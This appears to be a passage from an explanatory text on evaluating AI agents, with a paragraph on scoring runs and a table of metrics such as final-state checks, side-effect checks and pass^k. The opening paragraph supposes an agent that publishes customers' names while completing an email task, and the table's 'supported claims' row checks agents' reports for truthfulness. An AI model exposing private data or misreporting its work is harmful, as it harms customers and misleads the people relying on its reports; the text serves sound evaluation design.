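If a tester averaged the rows, an attractive chart could offset wrong totals. The tester could instead require a correct final state and no serious side effects, and compare votes, cost and waiting time only among the agents that meet both conditions. Agent C wins this run under that rule. Five runs would be too few to choose between A and C on reliability, but A would still fail if it published the customers' names each time, however many correct emails it sent.

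| Metric | What it shows | What it needs | Can testers use it live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element and step accuracy | whether the agent chose the same elements and operations as a person did | recorded solutions | no, because a new request has no recorded solution |
| Click accuracy | whether the agent can find a described target on a screen | screenshots with marked targets | only if people mark the targets afterwards |
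| Supported claims | whether the agent's report is true | the trace, and sometimes the web | yes |
| Final-state check | whether the requested result exists | an expected result and access to the files or database | only if somebody works out the right result |
| Side-effect check | whether the agent changed anything it shouldn't have | a record of the state before and after, and a list of allowed changes | partly, with the user's permission |
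| Unstated requirements | whether the agent respected what the user took for granted | criteria that people agree on | partly, by asking the user afterwards |
| pass^k | whether the agent succeeds every time | repeated runs from the same starting state | only on copies, because real actions would repeat |
| Cost and waiting time | what the user pays and how long the work takes | usage records and one price list | yes |
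| Number of corrections | how much help the agent needed | the conversation | yes, though users correct only what they notice |
| Interaction-as-a-Judge | whether an application works when somebody uses it | a capable agent and a safe copy of the application | yes, on a copy |
| User's vote or approval | whether the visible result suits the user | a user who looks at the result | yes |
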